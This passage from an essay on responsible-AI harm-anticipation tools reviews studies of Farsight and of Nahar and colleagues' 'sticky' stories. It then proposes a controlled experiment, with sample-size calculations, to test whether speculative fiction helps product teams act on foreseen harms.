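It is less clear whether the extra harms were worth listing. Seven people experienced in responsible AI, four of whom had co-written the paper, rated how likely and how severe each harm was, without knowing which tool had prompted it. The average ratings didn't change, and the raters barely agreed. Three of them rated the likelihood that a wrong summary would damage a journalist's reputation as 1, 4 and 3 out of 4.

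Participants also thought differently about harm. Before using a tool, most began by considering what might break, and afterwards more began with who would use the feature. Some suggested remedies without being asked, such as letting people appeal when the detector removes their posts. But one was anxious because there seemed to be little they could do about misuse, and another warned that "People have an empathy quota", so awareness without a remedy might use up concern that could do more good elsewhere.

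All of this took about an hour, and nobody checked what the participants built later. The features also belonged to the researchers, so participants had no product of their own to change. Farsight used PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023, and its examples are simple tools that summarise or classify text. A team sketching an AI agent today has to think about what the software might do over several hours, and a short prompt may reveal very little about that.

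### How much of this is speculation

Farsight is only loosely related to speculative design. It asks people to think about consequences early and invents uses that haven't happened yet, but it describes each use in a single sentence, with no object to examine and no character or imagined world. The result therefore supports the broader idea that people can learn to look ahead, but it doesn't show whether a fictional product would help more than another kind of prompt.

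The warning symbol works against speculation in one respect, because it measures resemblance to past news and so might give no warning about a product that could cause a new kind of harm. Participants rated the news reports as less useful than Farsight's other features, partly because some weren't relevant to their prompt. They rated the invented uses more highly, which mildly favours imagination over news.

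Newer tools differ in how much they rely on fiction. *AI LEGO* (2025) provides a checklist of possible harms for each stage of development, for industry teams in which some members don't develop AI. *ECHO* (2025) generates a short fictional scene for every pairing of an affected person with a type of AI bias, and then people and language models choose the likely harms from a list. *RiskLens* (2026) ranks real past incidents for a new product based on the product's technical, operational and user-facing features, which might fix the problem of irrelevant news.

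The best test so far of what a story adds comes from *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (Nahar, Yang and colleagues, 2025; RAI means responsible AI). The researchers first watched meetings at a technology organisation in 2023 and found that many data scientists ignored its ethics templates. One said she would use them only if she had to. Nahar and colleagues suspected that earlier studies of such tools had mostly attracted volunteers who already cared about ethics.

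One program writes "sticky" stories about the participant's own project. In one example, maintenance software learns that only one employee, David, uses an office's accessible lift and keeps postponing repairs. He gets trapped for hours during the annual shareholder meeting. The program searches for people whom a team might overlook, rewrites predictable stories, and keeps the two most severe.

Nahar and colleagues advertised a study about evaluating machine learning in general, to find people who didn't already care about ethics. Most of the 29 participants they picked did not see responsible AI as a priority. Each completed part of an ethics assessment of their own project without a story, then another part after seeing either two sticky stories or two ordinary AI-written ones of similar length. Those who saw sticky stories spent about ten times as long identifying harms as those who saw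 ordinary ones, and found five times as many new categories of harm.

The study in effect compared vivid fiction with general descriptions of harm, which makes it a better comparison than it may seem. When Nahar and colleagues rated samples of both kinds of story, only about 2% of the ordinary ones counted as concrete, compared with all of the sticky ones. But the sticky stories also described worse and more surprising harms, so we can't tell whether people responded to the storytelling or to the harm itself. About one in ten sticky stories was judged irrelevant to the product, sometimes because it was too dramatic.

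One participant planned to filter harmful comments out of his training data and said he "would be motivated to do that". His intention concerned a real project, whereas Farsight's participants worked with borrowed features and couldn't form such intentions. Nahar and colleagues didn't follow up on the projects.

The healthcare experiment by Zhao and colleagues has a similar problem. Its control group received no plain description of the harms in the stories. The groups that read stories also saw five extra introductory slides on using stories to think about harms and benefits, which may explain part of the difference. All participants already had some interest or coursework in AI ethics or its documentation.

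### An experiment that would isolate the fiction

To find out what the fiction contributes, researchers would have to give people the same harms in two forms. Suppose a team is building the AI agent that negotiated Denise's rent. The plain version might be a list:

- The agent may accept a recurring cost that the user would have refused.
- The user may not notice in time to object.
- A fee for objecting may deter people with little money.
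- Neither side may have read the agreement.

The speculative version is the leaflet from 2031, which includes all four harms. The person who makes the leaflet should also write the list, so that both contain the same information.

Each team would bring two features it plans to build in the next few months, such as negotiating rent and arranging repairs. A coin toss would decide which feature gets a list and which gets a fiction, and another would decide the order. The team would spend 45 minutes on each, with the same facilitator and the same final question about what, if anything, to change. Comparing each team with itself removes differences between teams, such as how careful they are or how much time they have before launch.

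Six months later, an assistant would go through the specifications, tickets and minutes and remove phrases that reveal which session a feature had, such as a ticket called "the Denise problem". Someone who doesn't know which feature had which session would then read them and record whether the team had made a dated change that addresses one of the four harms. The reader should separately record changes that address harms in neither version, because fiction is supposed to help people think of things its author didn't.

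Several designers should make the fictions, because a good result from one designer's work might only reflect that person's skill at writing leaflets. Each feature would need its own fiction, as it did for Google's teams, but Nahar and colleagues' program can draft a story in a few minutes, and a designer could start from that.

The number of teams depends on how often they change something, which nobody has measured. Suppose a team changes the plan for a feature 20% of the time after a list and 40% of the time after a fiction. To begin with the simpler version, in which each team gets only one form, the usual formula for the number of teams in each group is:

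*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates of change. The factor of 7.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size and a risk of a false alarm of at most 5%. The bracket is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.6, or 0.40. Multiplying by 7.84 and dividing by 0.2² gives 78.4, so each group needs 79 teams.

| Teams that change something after a list | After a fiction | Teams in each group | Total |
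|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 59 | 118 |
| 20% | 40% | 79 | 158 |
| 20% | 30% | 291 | 582 |

If every team does both, each team serves as its own comparison, so the total for the middle row falls from 158 teams to 79. It falls further if teams that change one feature also tend to change the other. To allow for a fifth of the teams dropping out or canceling a feature, the researchers should start with 99 rather than 79.

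If the same team uses both forms, the first can affect how it handles the second. A team that has just read about Denise may also look more carefully at the repairs feature, which would make the list seem better than it is. To avoid this, the researchers could give each team only one form and recruit all 158, or 198 with the same allowance for dropouts.

Farsight's experiment could be much smaller because it measured how many harms people listed, and the average gain was very large, about 1.2 times the typical variation between people. A good story's advantage over a good list is likely to be smaller. If it were half the typical variation, detecting it would take 2 × 7.84 ÷ 0.5², or 63 people in each group. That is a reasonable size for a pilot. If the stories showed no advantage even in the number of harms people list, the larger study would be hard to justify.

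One company would struggle to recruit even 99 teams quickly. Several companies could share the work, although their lawyers might object to outsiders reading product plans. Open-source AI projects would avoid that problem, but their volunteers may find it easier than employees do to act on a concern.
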